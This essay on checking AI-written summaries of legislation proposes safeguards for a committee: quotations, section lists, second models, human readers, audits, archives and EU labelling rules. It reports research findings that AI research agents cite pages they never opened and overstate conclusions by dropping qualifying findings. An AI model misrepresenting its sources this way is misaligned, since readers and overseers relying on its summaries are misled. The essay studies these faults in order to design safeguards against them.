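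Most readers don't follow the references in AI answers. Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Their satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. The study is tiny, but its participants had more reason to check references than most people, because their task was to judge accuracy. On the Washington Post's site, readers opened a cited article after about 14% of searches, far more often than Google's users do.

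Readers may check sources a little more with practice. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from Asta, a research assistant whose citations open a card with the supporting excerpt. Users clicked on this evidence at a 27% higher rate at their fourth query than at their first, though some of that increase may have come from less careful users giving up before their fourth query. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) goes further, with an interface that reveals the evidence behind a citation in small steps, so that a doubtful reader can check some of it without opening a whole paper.

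Links also affect readers who ignore them. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports another finding from the Ipsos survey for publishers. Trust in an AI answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the cited source and around 10% when they completely distrusted it. If the same holds for bills, links to the official text would make the committee's page look more authoritative to members who never click them.

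Researchers disagree about how often citations are right. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models write research reports, then checked the links themselves in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026). For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark with much better results. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers biomedical citations, and *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) covers investment research.

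| Source | Share of claims or citations that the cited source supported |
|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues, leading commercial models | 39% to 77% |
| Benchmark cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* | 78% to 94% |
| *OpenBioRQ* | 84%, at least in part |
| *Deep FinResearch Bench* | 80% to 90% |

Part of the disagreement comes from strict marking. Onweller and colleagues failed a claim if its support was absent or uncertain, and they applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. The judge in *OpenBioRQ* read only the title and abstract of each cited paper, so it may have rejected claims that the full text supports. But some errors are clear. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, a report said that the UK's competition regulator closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, and linked to a government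 page that gives the date as 3 November.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from two to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

A model can cite a page without opening it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* that GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, the models relied on search results. Luna's results were extracts with a median length of 585 characters, too short to include most of a document's qualifications.

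A model that summarises one bill is given the whole text, so its links should be much more reliable than these. Its links still can't reveal the missing exemption, because the page has no sentence about it to link.

### Quotation in place of paraphrase

Quotation makes misstatement less likely. If the page quotes the exemption from the bill, the model can't change 40 beds to 50 without altering the quotation, and a simple program can catch that by searching the bill for the exact words. The program needs no judgement and makes almost no mistakes.

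In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three research systems in which some models search and take notes while another writes the final report. Verbatim extracts contained mistakes 3.8% of the time in one system and 6.4% in another. Notes that combined several documents had mistakes in roughly 50% to 70% of sentences. Paraphrases of a single document had error rates of 0.9% and 14.9%, so much of the danger seems to come from combining documents rather than from paraphrasing. The comparison also favours extracts, because a missing citation counted as a mistake in a paraphrase but not in an extract.

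The researchers then gave one system's report writer the extracts instead of the notes. Its citation precision rose from 88% to 94%, and the share of claims with adequate citations rose from 65% to 70%, although the second gain could be due to chance. The reports' overall quality hardly changed.

Extracts mislead readers when they lose their context, as the generator rule does when quoted without its exemption. Legal wording is also long and tiring to read, which is why people ask for summaries. A reasonable compromise is to quote only the words that create a duty, an exemption or a payment, and paraphrase the rest.

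### A required list of what the summary leaves out

An institution could require each summary to state what it omits. This would address omissions directly and give readers a reason to open the source.

Asking the model what it left out is unreliable. Copilot, for example, overlooked the same character twice. In a stricter version, a program lists every section of the bill, and the model must either say in one line what each section does or mark it "not summarised". If the 60-page bill has 30 sections, the list adds about a page. Section 24, on page 47, gets its own line, so a member who sees "Section 24, Application: not summarised" can look it up.

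Drafters can defeat the list by putting the exemption in a section called "Miscellaneous", and busy members can skip the list. Even so, the list exposes an omission that nobody could otherwise see.

The evidence for such requirements is indirect. Singha Roy and colleagues studied a related fault they call smoothing, in which a report draws a stronger or broader conclusion than its sources justify, often by leaving out findings that limit it. They gave models the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match the strength of claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of claims that their scoring model rated as materially overstated.

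| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Telling a model to report limits works best when it has read the pages that state them. Missing pages may help explain why some instructions fail, but they don't explain every failure. Peters and Chin-Yee gave their models the full text, and asking for accuracy still made most of them overgeneralise more. An institution should therefore give the tool the whole document instead of letting it search, and then test the wording of its instructions.

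### Comparing several models

Running two companies' models on the same bill makes shared errors less likely, but the benefit shrinks as the models' errors become more correlated. Suppose each model misses 10% of exemptions. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same one 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.40, the average between model families in the prediction-market study, both would miss it 4.6% of the time (0.1² + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9). That is less than half the risk of using one model, and running the second costs a few cents.

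Most of the extra work is in comparing the summaries. Nine busy members won't read two summaries of everything, so an aide or a program has to pick out the facts that appear in only one. The aide can use those differences to decide where to look in the bill. Agreement is much less informative, because the two models may both have skipped page 47.

### A second model as checker

A second model can also check the first one's work for mistakes before anyone reads it. In Singha Roy and colleagues' method, one model collects evidence for each claim and another, the "skeptic", collects evidence that limits or contradicts it. A third then scores the claim.

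To test whether the evidence was useful, the researchers gave it to the models that had written the reports and asked them to revise. On a checklist written by experts, Luna's score rose by 4.4 points and Sonnet's by 12.0, compared with only 0.4 and 1.1 when they revised without new material. The evidence worked at least as well as the full documents and was only a tenth to a fifth as long. But the revised reports were two to three times as long as the originals. Longer reports can cover more of a checklist, but they don't suit a committee that wants one page.

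Checkers also raise questionable flags. When the scoring model flagged a claim as materially overstated, a human annotator agreed 62% of the time, so an aide would dismiss almost four in ten flags. The two human annotators gave the same score on 58% of claims, about as often as the model matched this annotator (56%).

In *OpenBioRQ*, two AI judges agreed with each other much more (a kappa of 0.76) than either did with a person (0.29 and 0.51). The person was not an expert and checked only a sample, so the AI judges may often have been right. But an institution can't treat agreement between two models as equivalent to two people independently approving a page.

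A checker needs to see the final text. In one of the systems Hirsch and colleagues studied, 85% of the errors in finished reports came from the model that wrote the report, not the models that took notes. Checking only the notes would have missed most of those errors. Even when they see the final text, AI checkers are far better at catching additions and alterations than at catching omissions.

In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), peer reviewers saw that AI could speed up citation checking but were reluctant to rely on its verdicts. Some suggested dividing the work between people and software. For summaries, software could sensibly check quotations, numbers and section references, while people decide whether anything important is missing.

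### People who read the source

An institution can weaken all four premises for some documents by assigning named people to read them in full. Each reader has gone to the source, can notice an omission, can correct it, and probably doesn't share the model's habits. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's comparison, a second human reader added almost twice as many new sentences as a second model did.

An aide assigned to a bill should read it and write down its main points before she sees the AI summary, so that the summary doesn't shape her reading.

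Reading a full document takes a long time, but checking a summary of it sentence by sentence can take even longer. The people who checked reports for Hirsch and colleagues took about 10 minutes per sentence, so a 20-sentence summary would take more than three hours. Those reports drew on many web pages, so sentences about a single bill should be faster to check. At 250 words a page, the generator bill has 15,000 words, which the aide can read in about an hour. She would also see the exemption, which she would never find by checking the summary's sentences.

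A reader can still miss things, especially late in the day or in a field she doesn't know. No office can have someone read every document, so it needs a rule for choosing. It could assign readers to every bill about to get a vote and to a random sample of the others.

### What an audit of 200 summaries can find

Random checks show how well a summarising process works. Suppose 1% of an institution's summaries contain a material omission. The chance that a randomly chosen summary is free of one is 0.99, so the chance that 200 checks find at least one is:

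1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

This assumes that the checkers read the source and recognise every material omission. That is optimistic, because doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of the errors.

| How the checkers work | Material omissions they recognise | Chance that 200 checks find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole source, very carefully | 100% | 87% |
| Read the whole source, less carefully | 50% | 63% |
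| Read the source as well as the doctors did | 30% | 45% |
| Look up only what the summary mentions | 0% | 0% |

An audit also finds nothing if its form doesn't count omission as a failure, which is a weakness of the Home Office's current form.

An audit that finds no omissions is weaker evidence than it seems. If 200 checks, all done without error, find no omissions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, because a process with that rate would pass such an audit one time in 20. Detecting a 1% rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 checks. At an hour each, even 200 checks would take one person more than five weeks.

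The audit gives the institution a reason to change the tool, the instructions or the list of documents that people must read, but it protects few readers directly. If a legislature circulates 500 summaries a year and five have material omissions, checking 200 of them will find two on average, and the other three will reach members.

### Keeping and indexing originals

Members can make these checks and correct the summary only if the institution keeps the original documents. An index speeds up correction by letting a member go from a line in the summary to section 24 without searching 60 pages.

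The copy has to be the version the model read, because legislators amend bills and web pages change or disappear. Hirsch and colleagues avoided this problem by checking reports against the documents saved in each system's logs instead of downloading the pages again. An archive can also expose invented sources. *Deep FinResearch Bench* includes a true claim about a $35 billion takeover with a broken link. Its researchers searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and concluded that the cited page had never existed.

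Recordings are more expensive to store than text, and privacy rules may require a firm to delete some of them. In that case, the firm could keep the passages each decision relied on, or ask participants to confirm the notes before it deletes the recording. Even a complete archive is useful only if someone has a reason to consult it.

### Disclosure and the EU's rules

If a label names the model and the person who checked its work, readers can tell whether anyone has read the source and whether two summaries come from the same model. They can't tell either from a bare "AI-generated" label, which also seems to do little to protect them, judging by the experiments with review summaries and accident clips.

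Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required labels on some AI-written text. The European Commission set out its interpretation of the rule two weeks earlier in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Organisations that use AI to write or alter text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The label must be clear to an ordinary reader, so a line in the terms of use is not enough.

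The European Commission gives the example of a newspaper that posts an AI summary of its own reporter's article about a town council decision. The paper must label the summary unless it qualifies for an exemption, which has two conditions:

- **Review.** Someone with relevant knowledge has examined the substance of the text, or an editor with the power to change or reject it has exercised real control. Fact-checking is the minimum. Spell-checking, automated review and a quick approval don't count.
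- **Responsibility.** A person or organisation takes legal responsibility for publishing the text, and readers can easily find out who that is.

The exemption lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off. According to the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026), the rule ties disclosure to how a newsroom organises its editorial oversight. This gives publishers a good incentive, because editors have to do real checking to avoid the label.

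The rule applies only to published text, so it doesn't cover a committee's private briefing on an organisation's internal network or a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user. The review condition also has a gap, because a fact-checker could approve the generator page without noticing the missing exemption. The guidelines define review broadly enough to include a search for omissions, but the only minimum they set is a check for accuracy.

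Article 50(4) doesn't require anyone to keep the source document. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, a law firm's reading of the guidelines, concludes that publishers will need documented editorial workflows with named responsibility. Such a record can prove that an editor reviewed a summary, but the publisher also needs the source to check later whether the review was any good.

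A separate duty requires AI developers to mark their systems' output in a form that software can read. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that developers whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. These marks could help a newsroom notice that a press release is AI-written, but they don't show what the release omits.

### A briefing process for one committee

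The nine-member committee could combine these safeguards at modest cost. The left column of the table lists the steps in order, applied to the generator bill.

| Step | Fault it would catch | Fault that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk files the exact version of the bill and the laws it amends | Confusion about which text the page describes | Any mistake in the page itself |
| A model summarises the full text, quotes every duty and sum of money, and links each sentence to its section; a program checks the quotations | "Monthly" tests in a quotation where the bill says "annual" | The missing exemption |
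| A program lists the sections that the page doesn't mention | The missing exemption, if a member looks up section 24 | An exemption inside a section that the page does mention |
| Another company's model answers fixed questions from the bill: who is exempt, who pays, when it starts, which laws it changes | The missing exemption, and the state's duty to pay for inspections | Anything that no question covers |
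| An aide reads the whole bill before seeing the page, then compares the two | An unusual clause that both models treated as minor | Facts outside the bill, such as how many homes have fewer than 40 beds |
| The clerk publishes the page with a label, the aide's name and an address for corrections, and sends it to care-home owners and residents' groups | The number of small homes, or the danger of carbon monoxide | An error that suits everyone who notices it |
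| Staff audit a random sample of pages against the bills each year | A model that keeps dropping exemptions | The omission in a bill that has already become law |

Suppose the page omits the exemption 10% of the time. The list of sections fails to lead anyone to it in half of those cases, the second model misses it 10% of the time, and the aide misses it 20% of the time. If these failures are independent, all four would fail on one bill in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2), compared with one in ten for the page alone.

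The safeguards won't be fully independent. For example, the bill might have no exemption clause and instead define a care home, in section 2, as "a home with 40 or more beds". The page mentions section 2, so the program doesn't list it. The second model, asked who is exempt, may answer that nobody is, which is correct in a narrow sense. If so, only the aide is left to catch the omission, and the chance that the committee doesn't learn of it before the page goes out is now 20%. The clerk could add a fixed question about how the bill defines its main terms, but a drafter who wants to hide something can find another way.

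The aide's hour reading each bill is the most time-consuming step before the vote, but it is the last one the committee should cut. At 40 bills a year, it adds up to about one working week. Sending the page to outsiders takes less staff time and catches problems that no one could find by reading the bill. However, the committee must circulate the page a few days before the vote, and some committees would rather not give opponents that long.

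A late amendment could still get through. If the sponsor rewrites section 24 on the morning of the vote, the page will describe the earlier version, which is also the one the aide read. An attentive member would notice the old version number on the page and could ask for a delay while the aide reads the new section. If the majority refuses, the members will have only the sponsor's account of what changed.
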